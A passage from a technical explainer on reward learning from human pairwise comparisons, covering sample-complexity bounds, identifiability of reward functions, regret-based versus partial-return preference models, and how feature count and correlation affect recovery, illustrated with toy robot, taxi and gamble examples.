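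In the analysis by Zhan and colleagues, longer trajectories weaken the guarantee in two ways. The number of labels required grows with at least the fourth power of the number of steps. When most steps earn some reward, the largest possible partial return also grows in proportion to length, so κ grows exponentially. They propose asking people to compare two actions in a single state by their long-run values. The exponential factor then depends on the most reward that one wrong action can lose, which is usually much less than the total reward of a whole trajectory because the agent can recover afterwards.

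The same ability to recover can make the values of two actions nearly equal again. In the corridor, the long-run values of staying and leaving differ by only 0.01, so an owner comparing the two actions would again need to give about 108,000 answers, while ten comparisons of hundred-step clips would be enough. Single actions are easier to compare when a mistake loses a lot of reward and is hard to undo, and long clips are easier when small losses add up.

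### A measure of hardness for a whole task

Real tasks have many states and actions, and the available comparisons are often spread unevenly among them. Chen and Tan (2024) extended the inverse-square law to this setting in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*. In their set-up, a learner receives a fixed set of n comparisons and must choose one action in every state, such as one response to every prompt. Rewards are linear in known features, and the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model. Regret is the average reward the learner loses by not choosing the best action.

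The method computes how often each option won in each pair that people compared, clips the most extreme shares to the range possible under the largest allowed reward, and converts the shares to log odds. To estimate the reward gap between any two actions, it takes a weighted sum of these log odds, with weights w chosen so that the pairs' feature differences, weighted the same way, add up to the feature difference between the two actions. Such weights exist only if the feature differences of the compared pairs span all the differences that matter. Many sets of weights usually qualify, and the method uses the one that minimises the sum of w²/N, where N is the share of the n comparisons devoted to each pair. This minimum is called γ.

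The constant γ reflects how efficiently the data measure a particular gap. It is 1 when every comparison is between the two options in question. It is 4 when half the comparisons are between the first option and a third, and half are between the second option and that same third. This is the factor of four found for the route through the study. If the owner's answers are spread evenly over all three pairs of rooms, γ is 2 for each gap, because direct and indirect evidence combine.

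The hardness of the whole task is

H = max γ/Δ²,

where Δ is the gap between the best action in a state and another action in the same state, and the maximum runs over all such actions and states. Only gaps to the best action count. With evenly spread answers and all three rooms open, the robot should go to the study, the smallest relevant gap is 0.9, and H is about 2.5. The near tie between the kitchen and the hall plays no part, because the robot wants neither. If someone locks the study, the robot has to choose between the two close rooms, and H jumps to 200.

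Chen and Tan prove that once n is large enough, the expected regret of their method is at most exp(−n/(C·H)), where C is a constant. The proof resembles the one for a majority vote. The variance of the error in an estimated gap is at most a constant times γ/n. The method chooses the wrong action only if the error exceeds Δ, and the probability of this falls exponentially in nΔ²/γ. The action for which this probability falls most slowly dominates the regret, which is why H is a maximum.

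If all n answers compare the same two states, whose rewards differ by Δ, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the majority is wrong with probability at most about exp(−nΔ²/8). For the kitchen and the hall, this bound is exp(−n/800), so it falls tenfold with every 1,800 or so additional answers.

To show that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on H, Chen and Tan construct a second task in which the right answer is different but the data look almost the same. In the flat, this would be a second owner for whom the kitchen is worth 0.1 less than the hall. The first owner picks the kitchen 52.5 per cent of the time and the second 47.5 per cent, and the learner must infer from the answers which owner it serves. A learner that always chose the kitchen would never fail the first owner but would always fail the second, so the bound has to concern the sum of the two error rates. How well a learner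 can tell the owners apart depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their answers, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here the divergence is only 0.005 per answer. By another standard inequality, the two error rates add up to at least half of exp(−0.005n) for any learner. The exponent is again proportional to nΔ², but its constant differs from that in the upper bound by a factor of four.

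The general theorem covers tasks in which one action is at least four times as hard to rule out as any other, where γ/Δ² measures this difficulty. Every such task has a partner task, between one and eight times as hard, such that any algorithm's expected regrets on the two add up to at least exp(−n/(C′·H)) for large n, where C′ is another constant. Such tasks exist at every level of hardness, so no algorithm can improve on the order of H in the exponent for all tasks.

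The two constants depend on the largest reward that the model allows, because of saturation at large gaps. H can therefore be used to compare tasks or ways of distributing comparisons, but not to calculate how many labels a particular project needs. A version of the upper bound for sequential decisions replaces the gap between actions with the gap in average reward between the best policy and another policy, and requires the learner to already know the transition probabilities.

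Chen and Tan also simulated a task with two states, ten actions per state and gaps that increase in steps of 0.05. Their method did worse than the pessimistic maximum-likelihood method of Zhu and colleagues with few comparisons and better with more than about 150. This is only weak support for the exponential rate, because the advantage appeared long before the method could reliably separate the closest actions. Even after 400 comparisons, an estimated gap has a typical standard error of about 0.2, which is four times the smallest gap.

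### Why other guarantees fall only as 1/√n

Most earlier guarantees bound regret at order 1/√n, which falls far more slowly than an exponential. The two results are compatible because the exponential bound holds the task fixed as the data grow, while the 1/√n bounds are worst-case and must hold for every possible task at each n, including the one whose gap makes regret largest at that n.

For a single pair, the expected regret of a majority vote is Δ times the probability that the vote is wrong. The table gives this regret, computed with the normal approximation, for two fixed gaps and for the gap that maximizes it.

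| Comparisons | Regret at Δ = 0.1 | Regret at Δ = 0.01 | Worst gap for this number | Regret at the worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.0048 | 0.15 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.0057 | 0.0044 | 0.048 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.00000003 | 0.0031 | 0.015 | 0.0034 |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 0.00057 | 0.0048 | 0.0011 |

At a gap of 0.1, the regret drops sharply after a few thousand comparisons. At a gap of 0.01, it stays close to 0.005, the regret of a coin flip, until n reaches the tens of thousands. Chen and Tan's theorem allows for this long flat stretch by requiring n to be large enough. The gap with the highest regret is about 1.5/√n, so it shrinks as the data grow. This gap is small enough to cause frequent mistakes but large enough for them to matter, and the regret there is about 0.34/√n.

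Chen and Tan also prove a bound of this second kind for their own method. It holds for every n and is of order 1/√n, slightly better than the √(log n/n) they derive from the result of Zhu and colleagues. Similar rates arise when people give scores instead of choices. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which fitting the differences between scores achieves a regret of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

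A developer who knows roughly how close the options are can use the exponential rate to plan how many comparisons to collect, but the gaps are usually unknown before collection starts. For the kitchen and the hall, about 2,200 comparisons reduce the expected regret to 0.001. Guaranteeing the same expected regret whatever the gap between the two options takes about 116,000 comparisons.

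## What unlimited comparisons can and cannot determine

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it. The difference in reward between the kitchen and the hall is identifiable however small it is, although a near tie takes many comparisons to measure. Other facts about a reward function are not identifiable, because reward functions that differ on them predict exactly the same answers.

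Knox and colleagues define exactly when a preference model is identifiable. They assume that, for a given task, true reward function, discount factor and segment length, people who follow the model compare every possible pair of segments infinitely often. The model is identifiable if every combination of reward function and discount factor that fits the answers as well as possible has the same optimal policies as the true combination, whatever the task, the true reward and the segment length. This definition assumes much more data than real datasets contain, since they leave out most pairs, and it requires only the best policy to be right.

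### Telling slow from impossible

More answers can distinguish two reward functions that lead to different decisions only if the functions predict different preference probabilities for at least one pair of segments that people might compare. Enough answers about that pair will then show which function is wrong. If the predictions agree on every pair, only a different kind of question can distinguish the functions.

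A fitted model has too many alternatives to check one by one, but the Fisher information can be used to check them all at once. With several unknown rewards, it is a matrix, and each eigenvalue measures how precisely the data determine one combination of the rewards. A combination with a small eigenvalue is learned slowly, and one with an eigenvalue of exactly zero is unidentifiable.

With the hall's reward set to 0, comparing the clip "kitchen, then study" with "hall, then hall" can determine the sum of the kitchen's and study's rewards but not each room's reward. A thousand of these comparisons give an eigenvalue of 375 for the sum and 0 for the difference between the two rewards. A million raise the first eigenvalue to 375,000 but leave the second at 0. Adding 100 comparisons of the kitchen with the hall to the original thousand raises the second eigenvalue to about 12 and gives the kitchen's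 reward a standard error of 0.20.

A cruder check is to quadruple the data. The standard error of an identifiable quantity roughly halves, while an unidentifiable one stays just as uncertain. Fitting software can hide this because it often adds a small penalty on large rewards, which makes the answer unique. In the example, the penalty would split the total of 1.1 evenly and give each room 0.55, however many people had compared the two clips. A Bayesian prior can also make the estimate look precise, but the precision along the unidentified combination comes entirely from the prior.

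### An added constant

Adding the same amount to every reward does no harm in the flat, but it can do great harm when the robot can end the task. Suppose the robot loses 1 at every step until it reaches its charging dock, where the task ends. The best policy is to go straight there. If the learner adds 2 to every reward, each step earns 1 and the robot avoids the dock for as long as it can. This error raises the totals of two clips of equal length by the same amount, so no comparison between them reveals it. The sign of a step's reward also decided whether the robot left in the corridor example, but there more answers would have settled the sign.

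Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments. In grid worlds where episodes could end early, fitting partial returns without a correction performed catastrophically with both simulated and human choices. They suspect that this problem partly explains why Christiano and colleagues, among others, gave all tasks a fixed length.

Another remedy is to treat the time after docking as further steps with a known reward of 0 and to let clips run on into it, which makes the constant identifiable. For example, the robot might dock after one step in one three-step clip and never dock in another. The partial returns are −1 and −3, so people choose the first clip 88 per cent of the time. Under the shifted reward the returns would be 1 and 3, and people would choose the first clip only 12 per cent of the time.

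One-step clips also contain no information about the discount factor γ. Suppose the robot can stay in the kitchen for a reward of 0.1 per step, or walk for five unrewarded steps to the study, where the reward is 1 per step. Walking is worth more if γ = 0.9 (5.9 versus 1), but staying is worth more if γ = 0.5 (0.20 versus 0.06). People who follow the partial-return model make the same choices between single steps in both cases, so the designer has to supply γ separately.

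### Comparisons that do not connect

States and comparisons form a graph, with a line between any two states that people have compared. If the graph splits into disconnected pieces, the comparisons determine the reward differences within each piece but not between pieces. For example, if the owner of a house compares upstairs rooms only with one another, and downstairs rooms only with one another, each floor's rewards are known only up to a constant. Adding the same constant to every room's reward is harmless, but a robot on the stairs needs to know the difference between the two floors' constants to choose a floor.

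A few comparisons between floors make the constant identifiable, but their small number limits the precision of the estimate. With a million comparisons on each floor and only 100 between floors, the standard error of the gap between the floors is at least 0.2.

Datasets for language models usually compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt forms a separate piece with its own free constant. This constant doesn't affect which response is best, but it makes scores for different prompts incomparable. *ResponseRank* (2025) warns that comparisons made only within a domain such as poetry have a similar limitation. A neural network will still output scores for a poem and a computer program, but the difference between those scores comes from how the network generalises. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats learned reward differences as identified only where the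 comparisons provide coverage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states the equivalent rule for rewards computed from features: comparisons can identify only the directions in the weights that affect reward differences.

### How noise reveals the size of a gap

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes each piece of feedback by its *feasible set*, the set of reward functions compatible with it. If an owner who never errs prefers the kitchen to the hall, the feasible set contains every reward function in which the kitchen is worth at least as much as the hall. If the owner instead follows the Bradley–Terry model, and enough answers show that they prefer the kitchen 52.5 per cent of the time, the set contains only reward functions in which the kitchen is worth exactly 0.1 more than the hall.

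Errorless choices can still reveal the sizes of reward differences if people compare longer clips. An errorless owner prefers eleven steps in the kitchen, worth 1.1, to one step in the study and ten in the hall, worth 1. The owner also prefers the second clip to nine steps in the kitchen and two in the hall, worth 0.9. The study is therefore worth between 9 and 11 times as much as the kitchen, and longer clips narrow the range. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, argue more generally that repetition over time can reveal the relative sizes that economists usually infer from choices between gambles. Repetition does not help when the robot can collect a reward only once.

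Recovering the sizes of reward gaps from noisy choices requires knowing the curve that links gaps to choice probabilities. Under the logistic curve, preference shares of 52.5 and 99.3 per cent correspond to gaps of 0.1 and 5, a ratio of 50. If people's errors followed a normal distribution instead, the same shares would imply a ratio of about 39. The choice of curve hardly matters for moderate gaps. Shares of 52.5 and 73.1 per cent imply a ratio of 10 under the logistic curve and 9.8 under the normal.

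With unlimited data, we can partly test the curve. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds for kitchen over hall and for study over kitchen must add up to the log odds for study over hall, so the model is wrong if they clearly don't.

The noise must also be the same for all comparisons, or vary in a known way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that if people label a pair correctly 90 per cent of the time, doubling the noise lowers that to 75 per cent. If the noise doubles for only some pairs, their reward gaps look half as large relative to the rest. Xing proves that any reward function fits the choice probabilities if attention and default choices can differ freely from pair to pair.

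Two recent papers treat less extreme cases. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each response as having its own average reward and spread. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, so the paper proposes learning how often each response exceeds two fixed quality thresholds. If the errors are normal, a response that exceeds 0 about 84 per cent of the time and exceeds 1 exactly half the time must have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

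*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) has several experts compare options and allows some of them to give reversed answers. The learner estimates each expert's reliability, which can be negative. Reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so even unlimited answers cannot determine which of two opposite reward functions is correct. Knowing that a particular expert answers sincerely would be enough to choose between them.

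### How partial returns can hide the best policy

Knox and colleagues prove with two small examples that errorless choices based on partial return can leave the best policy undetermined. In the first, an agent chooses once between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, and a gamble, which is equally likely to win or lose. A loss gives a reward of −10. The agent should take the gamble if a win gives 11, because the gamble is then worth 0.5 on average, but not if a win gives 9, because it is then worth −0.5.

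The possible clips show a win, a safe outcome and a loss. An errorless rater who looks only at rewards ranks them in that order whichever action is better, so no number of comparisons can identify the better action. That depends on how much better a win is than the safe outcome, which the ranking does not show.

With Bradley–Terry noise, the reward for a win becomes identifiable, but estimating it can take many comparisons. People prefer the safe clip to the winning clip about once in 60,000 comparisons when a win earns 11, and about once in 8,100 when it earns 9. Even if the learner already knows the penalty for a loss, distinguishing these cases with 95 per cent reliability takes about 50,000 answers. If people chose more noisily, with a choice sensitivity of 0.1 instead of 1, the two probabilities would be 25.0 and 28.9 per cent, and about 1,400 answers would be enough.

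The second example is deterministic. From the starting state, an agent can end the task immediately or take a longer route of two steps. Suppose ending immediately gives a reward of −10 and each step on the longer route gives −4. The longer route then totals −8 and is better. If each of its steps gave −6, it would total −12 and be worse. In both cases, an errorless rater who sees one step at a time prefers any step on the longer route to the immediate exit.

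Two-step clips would be enough for this task, because the rater could see the whole longer route. But Knox and colleagues show how to build, for any fixed clip length, a task with a detour too long for the clip to show. If preferences are noisy, one-step clips are also enough here, because people would avoid the immediate exit 99.8 per cent of the time if the other steps each had a reward of −4, and 98.2 per cent of the time if each had a reward of −6. Noise does not help determine the added constant or the discount factor, because changing them leaves every choice probability the same.

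### Why choices based on regret pass the test

A clip's regret is the total long-run value its actions lose compared with the best action available at each step. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between regret and partial return with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because only the scrape has lowered the reward so far. The second has lower regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

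Their proof that regret identifies the best policy is short. A reward function that fits unlimited answers must reproduce all the choice probabilities, and therefore the order of the clips by regret. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the clip is optimal. The clips with the lowest regret therefore show which actions are optimal in each state, and those actions determine the optimal policies. The proof assumes only that people choose the clip with lower regret more than half the time and split evenly when regrets are equal, so it holds with or without noise.

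A rater who judges by regret ignores luck in the gamble. If a win earns 11, the gamble has no regret and the safe action has a regret of 0.5, so the rater prefers the gamble 62 per cent of the time. If a win earns 9, the rater prefers it 38 per cent of the time. About 40 answers are enough to distinguish the two cases, compared with 50,000 under partial return. However, an identifiable reward can still take many answers to recover. If a win earned 10.02, the regret of the safe action would be only 0.01, and the rater's answers would again split almost evenly.

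The model requires the rater to recognise good decisions, and therefore to know how the environment works. In the gamble, the rater must also prefer a clip that ends in a loss of 10 to a safe clip, as long as the bet was a good one. Knox and colleagues think that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they judge. A version of regret that includes luck is more natural for people who judge outcomes, but it fails on the gamble just as partial return does.

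Comparisons based on regret also determine less about the reward than about the policy. If a win earned 1 and a loss 0, the gamble would again be worth 0.5, and the rater would give the same answers as with rewards of 11 and −10. This ambiguity matters only when the odds change. If the chance of winning fell to a quarter, the gamble would be worth 0.25 under the first reward function and −4.75 under the second.

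### Fitting regret-based choices as partial returns

Most learners assume that people judge by partial return, whether or not they do. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret instead. The formula for the choice probabilities has the same form in both models, so the learner fits the wrong quantity and nothing in the fit reveals the error. It treats an action's *optimal advantage*, which is its regret with the sign reversed, as the reward for that step. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action.

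Exact advantages work well as rewards. An agent that always takes the best action collects a total of 0 and cannot do better, so the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. Training is also faster than with the true reward, because the reward for each action immediately reflects how much long-term return that action loses. This may explain why partial-return methods succeed even though partial return is a poor description of how people choose.

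Estimated advantages are less safe to use as rewards, because the comparisons again leave a constant undetermined. If the best actions get slightly more than 0, an agent can collect reward forever by going round in a loop, and if they get slightly less, it hurries to end the task. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues compared treating the estimates as rewards with taking the action that had the highest estimate. Results differed in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the better method could be predicted from the sign of the most rewarding loop's total reward and whether the best policy ended the task. Adding steps after the end of the task moved the best actions' estimates towards 0 but did not remove the bias. Taking the action with the highest estimate avoids the problem, but only if people judge by regret.

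### Separating what people want from what they believe

A rater may have the right goal but a mistaken belief about how to reach it. Marklund and Van Roy imagine a grid with a treasure on the right and a rater who thinks that an agent leaving the left edge reappears on the right. This rater prefers clips in which the agent moves left. A learner that assumes preferences are based on regret, and has a correct model of the grid, will infer that the rater values the left edge itself.

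Their alternative is the *bootstrapped return*, a clip's partial return plus the future reward the rater expects from its last state. The learner fits the rewards and these expectations together. The mistaken belief then appears as a high expectation at the left edge, and the learned reward stays on the treasure.

They prove that, under two assumptions, unlimited comparisons between clips of any length determine the reward up to a positive factor and an added constant. First, some reward function represents what the rater wants over an unending future. Second, the rater prefers the clip whose imagined continuation is better, and imagines a future in which the starting point has no lasting effect on how often each state occurs. The second assumption excludes a rater who thinks one early step could keep the robot in the study permanently.

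The table gives conclusions about whether unlimited data lead to a reward that matches what the rater wants. For choices based on regret, the learner is assumed to know how the environment works.

| How people choose | Fitted as partial return | Fitted as regret | Fitted as bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
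| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

The first "yes" does not contradict Knox and colleagues' examples, because Marklund and Van Roy consider tasks that never end and assume suitable data. In some cases in the bottom row, more data strengthen a wrong conclusion. Suppose one action earns 0 and another earns 0.5, but the clips always show the first leading to a state from which the rater expects a further reward of 1, and the second to a state from which the rater expects −1. The totals are 1 and −0.5, so the rater picks the clip with the worse action 82 per cent of the time. With more comparisons, a learner that assumes partial return becomes more confident that this action has the higher reward.

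Marklund and Van Roy tested their method with two simulated raters on a five-by-five grid. Both raters wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but one believed it could pass through the outer walls and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward from both. When the three-step clips ended in different states, the method needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the raters' expectations about the future were large, and faster when the clips ended in the same state, because the expectations then cancelled. The simulated raters followed the model exactly, so the experiment did not test whether real people do.

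### Which ambiguities are harmless

Under a general condition given by Skalse and colleagues, an ambiguity is harmless if all reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same result for the intended use, because the learner can then pick any of them. Otherwise, no later processing of the same data can make up for the ambiguity. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes the same approach to tasks with several objectives, first identifying which rewards produce the same comparisons and then determining what a learner can still guarantee.

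Many changes to a reward function are harmless for one use and harmful for another:

| Change to the reward | Harmless for | Harmful for |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same amount at every step | tasks of fixed length or without end | tasks the agent can end early |
| Multiply everything by a positive number | finding the best policy | training that weighs reward against a fixed penalty |
| Add a separate amount for each prompt | choosing among responses to one prompt | comparing responses to different prompts |
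| Change the sizes of gaps but keep the order | picking the best of several certain outcomes | gambles and sums over many steps |
| Potential shaping | finding the best policy in any environment | judging how good a single step is |
| Move reward between an action's possible outcomes, keeping the average | finding the best policy in the same environment | environments with different odds |

*Potential shaping* gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward for each move. If the kitchen's number is 5, the others are 0 and γ is 0.9, the robot gains 4.5 for entering the kitchen and loses 5 for leaving it a step later. Discounted by one step, the loss is also 4.5, so the visit brings no net gain. Over a whole future, shaping changes the total discounted reward by an amount that depends only on where the robot starts, so it cannot change the best policy. Choices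 based on regret cannot reveal shaping, but choices based on partial return can, because a clip may end before the robot has left the kitchen.

### Choosing when several rewards fit

The condition of Skalse and colleagues is pass-or-fail, so data can fail it even when the reward functions that fit would lead to almost equally good decisions. Lazzati and Metelli therefore measure how much reward a wrong choice could lose. In one of their examples, two reward functions fit the data. The first gives three actions rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the second gives them 1 − Δ, 1 and 0. The best action differs between the two, so the data fail the condition, but always taking the first action loses at most Δ.

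Their general rule is to combine all the feedback into one feasible set and choose the option whose largest possible loss over that set is smallest. They call this loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the intended use. In the example, they suggest mixing the first two actions equally, but this would lose 0.5 if the first reward function were true. Taking the first action with probability 1/(1 + Δ) minimises the worst-case loss. For Δ = 0.1, that probability is 91 per cent and the loss is at most about 0.09.

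The same rule gives a cautious answer to Knox and colleagues' gamble. Suppose an errorless rater has revealed only that a win is better than the safe outcome, and the designer knows that a win earns no more than 20. Always gambling could lose almost 5 on average, and so could always playing safe. Gambling half the time limits the loss to 2.5. If that loss is still too large, the designer needs another kind of feedback, such as a direct choice between the gamble and the safe action.

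Lazzati and Metelli also simulated a road on which an agent called Alice values three kinds of object differently. The task was to use six pieces of feedback about her reward to estimate how much better one driving policy was than another by that reward. The feedback was consistent with values from −0.62 to 1.02, so it did not determine which policy she preferred. They estimated the difference as the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. The true value was 0.39. Most existing methods choose an arbitrary reward function consistent with the feedback, which here could have led to an error of up to 1.64.

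The loss has to reflect how the reward function will be used, because numerical distance can be a misleading measure of how much two reward functions differ. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* notes that two reward functions can be arbitrarily close and still rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. For example, corridor rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 produce opposite rankings if the cupboard is worth 0.

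The worst-case guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm treats each comparison as a fixed inequality, so a single wrong label can exclude the true reward. For a near tie such as the kitchen and the hall, one answer is wrong 47.5 per cent of the time. A learner would first have to collect enough answers to establish which state is preferred, or replace the inequality with a range of reward gaps consistent with the observed shares of answers.

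## How the number of state features affects recovery

When people compared the rooms of a house only with others on the same floor, no number of answers could determine the reward difference between the floors, because each room was assumed to have its own reward. If the reward is instead a weighted sum of a room's size and daylight, comparisons upstairs can determine both weights, and so the reward of every room downstairs. Features let comparisons of some states reveal the rewards of others, as long as the same weights apply everywhere. However, each extra feature adds a weight to learn, and in some tasks the reward gaps also shrink as the number of features, d, grows.

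### The span condition

When people compare two options whose features differ by x, their answers reveal the reward gap w·x, where w is the vector of reward weights. Suppose another pair's features differ by z. If z is a combination of the differences that people compared, such as 2x₁ − x₂, then its reward gap is the same combination of the measured gaps, 2w·x₁ − w·x₂. Otherwise, some change in w alters w·z without changing any measured gap. A reward gap is therefore recoverable exactly when its feature difference lies in the *span* of the compared differences, which is the set of all their combinations.

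Suppose the passenger choosing between car journeys also dislikes walking to the pick-up point, so that the true reward falls by 0.1 per minute, 0.2 per dollar and 0.3 per 100 metres of walking. The passenger compares only two pairs of trips, but compares them as often as the learner likes. The table shows the feature differences between the trips in each pair, and the reward gap under the true weights (−0.1, −0.2, −0.3) and under a very different set, (0, 0.3, 0.7).

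| Advantage of one trip over the other | Minutes | Dollars | Walking (100 m) | True gap | Gap under the other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared: faster but dearer | −10 | +2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Compared: cheaper but further to walk | 0 | −2 | +1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Not compared: faster but further to walk | −10 | 0 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Not compared: cheaper | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The third row is the sum of the first two, so the learner can recover its gap although nobody compared those trips. The last row is not a combination of the first two, so those comparisons don't determine its gap. The other weights describe a passenger who doesn't care about time and enjoys paying and walking, but who would answer both questions with the same probabilities. A third comparison would distinguish the two sets of weights, but only if its feature difference is not a combination of the first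 two.

Chen and Tan prove that no algorithm can avoid this problem. They call a task consistent if the compared differences, which may come from any state, span the feature difference between every two actions available in the same state. For every task that fails this condition, there is another task with different weights but the same features and comparisons, such that any algorithm's expected regrets on the two tasks add up to more than some positive constant, however much data it has. With the two passengers, for example, a learner might have to choose between two trips that differ only by 2 dollars in price. If it picks the cheaper trip with probability q, its expected regret is 0.4(1 − q) for the true passenger and 0.6q for the other, so the sum is at least 0.4.

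Outside knowledge can sometimes make up for a missing comparison. All the weights that fit the passenger's answers have the form (−0.1 + t, −0.2 + 5t, −0.3 + 10t). If the designer knows that nobody enjoys walking, t can be at most 0.03, so each dollar spent lowers the passenger's reward by at least 0.05. The learner then knows that the cheaper trip is better, but not by how much. The designer can also check the span condition before anyone answers a question, because it depends only on the features of the pairs.

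### Features that rise and fall together

Real datasets may satisfy the span condition only barely. For example, longer taxi rides in one city almost always cost more. Suppose the differences in duration and in price both have mean 0 and variance 1 across the compared pairs, and a correlation of 0.99. Their covariance matrix then has an eigenvalue of 1.99 for the direction in which both features rise together and 0.01 for the direction in which one rises while the other falls.

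For n comparisons that are near ties, the variance of the estimated weights along a direction is about 4/n divided by that direction's eigenvalue. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 200 comparisons in the direction with the large eigenvalue and 40,000 in the direction with the small one. Each individual weight is a mixture of the two directions, so estimating it to a given precision takes about 50 times as many comparisons as it would if the features were uncorrelated.

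After 1,000 comparisons, the estimated reward gap between two rides has a standard error of 0.06 if one ride is a unit higher in both features, length and price. If it is a unit longer but a unit cheaper, the standard error is 0.89. Such a pair is about 14 standard deviations from a typical pair and hardly ever occurs in the data, so a test on other rides from the same city would not reveal the error. The error would matter once the city opened a fast but expensive toll road.

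Asking about the right pairs works much better than collecting more of the same data. If two rides are nearly tied in reward, and one is a unit longer while the other is a unit more expensive, comparing them gives as much information about the poorly known direction as 200 ordinary comparisons. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest asking about the pairs whose feature differences the earlier comparisons cover least well. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots. The robot uses statistical patterns in its teaching data to identify which features the data leave underspecified, then asks preference questions about those features.

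### How the error grows with the number of features

Zhu and colleagues give a general bound on the error of maximum likelihood. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ C·√((d + ln(1/δ))/(s²n) + λB²),

where the length on the left is measured with the matrix Σ + λI. The symbols have the following meanings.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ŵ and w | the fitted and the true weights |
| d and n | the number of features and the number of comparisons |
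| δ | the probability that the bound fails |
| Σ | the average of xxᵀ over all comparisons, where x is the feature difference |
| λ and I | a positive number that the analyst chooses, and the identity matrix |
| B and L | upper limits on the length of the weights and of any state's features |
| s | the slope of the logistic curve at a gap of LB, equal to 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)) |
| C | a constant |

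The length of a vector v under a matrix M is √(vᵀMv). With M = Σ, the squared length of the error ŵ − w is the average squared error in the reward gap over the pairs that people compared. The bound therefore limits the model's error on gaps like those in its own data. Ignoring λ and the small δ term, this average squared error is at most proportional to d/n. Saturation weakens the bound because a larger range of rewards reduces s.

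When all comparisons are near ties, the average squared error in large samples is 4d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. A typical error of 0.1 therefore requires 400d comparisons. That is 1,600 comparisons for 4 features, 40,000 for 100, and about 1.6 million for 4,096, the size of the last layer in some language models with 8 billion parameters.

The bound is the same whether or not the features are correlated, because the matrix Σ gives little weight to errors in directions that rarely appear in the data. If the two taxi features have a correlation of 0.99, a large error in the poorly known direction hardly affects the left-hand side. Multiplying the bound by √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) gives a bound on the error in predicting a new gap with feature difference z. This factor is about 1 for the rides that differ in the usual way and 14 for the unusual pair. Its square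 is the numerator in Chen and Tan's hardness H, so H already accounts for correlated features.

If the data do not cover some direction at all, Σ has no inverse and the analyst needs a positive λ. But the bound in that direction never falls below a multiple of B, the limit the analyst assumed from the start.

An action that the data cover badly may have a high fitted reward by chance. Zhu and colleagues construct a task with four actions in which choosing the action with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large n is. Their pessimistic method chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward over all weights within the error bound, which penalizes actions that the data cover badly. Its loss falls as 1/√n in the same task, and in general is at most the error bound multiplied by a coverage factor like the one above, computed for the features of the best policy.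 They also prove that, for more than six features and enough data, no method can guarantee a loss smaller than order √(d/n) in every task with the same coverage, so the dependence on d is unavoidable.

### When extra features shrink the gaps

The number of features, d, can also affect the size of the reward gaps. Suppose the weight vector and every feature difference have length 1, and the differences point in random directions. If the axes are rotated so that the weight vector points along the first axis, the reward gap is the first coordinate of the feature difference. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and all directions are equally likely, so each square is 1/d on average. The root-mean-square gap is therefore 1/√d, which is 0.5 with 4 features and 0.1 with 100. About 13 per cent of pairs have a gap below 0.1 with 4 features, compared with about 68 per cent with 100.

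Adding features increases the learner's error and shrinks the reward gaps between states. With d features and n comparisons, the average squared error is 4d/n and the average squared gap is 1/d. Keeping the typical error at half the typical gap therefore takes 16d² comparisons, which is 256 for 4 features and 160,000 for 100 features.

The result depends heavily on the scaling, as the following table shows.

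| What stays fixed as features are added | Typical gap, d = 4 | Typical gap, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the weights and length of the feature differences | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Length of the weights, and a typical difference of 1 in each feature | 1 | 1 |
| A weight of 0.5 on each feature, and a typical difference of 1 in each | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, every new feature gives people another reason to prefer one option, and the reward differences grow as √d. With 100 features, many comparisons are so one-sided that saturation becomes the main problem.

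Simulated tasks often fix the scale of the reward by convention. *Asking Smarter Questions*, for instance, limits the length of the weight vector to 1. For real people, the difference in reward between two trips is the same whether the analyst records 4 properties of each trip or 100. It shrinks only if the trips themselves change, for example if they differ slightly in many respects whose advantages and disadvantages largely cancel out. Adding irrelevant features to the same trips leaves the difference unchanged but gives the learner more weights to estimate.

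### Too many features or too few

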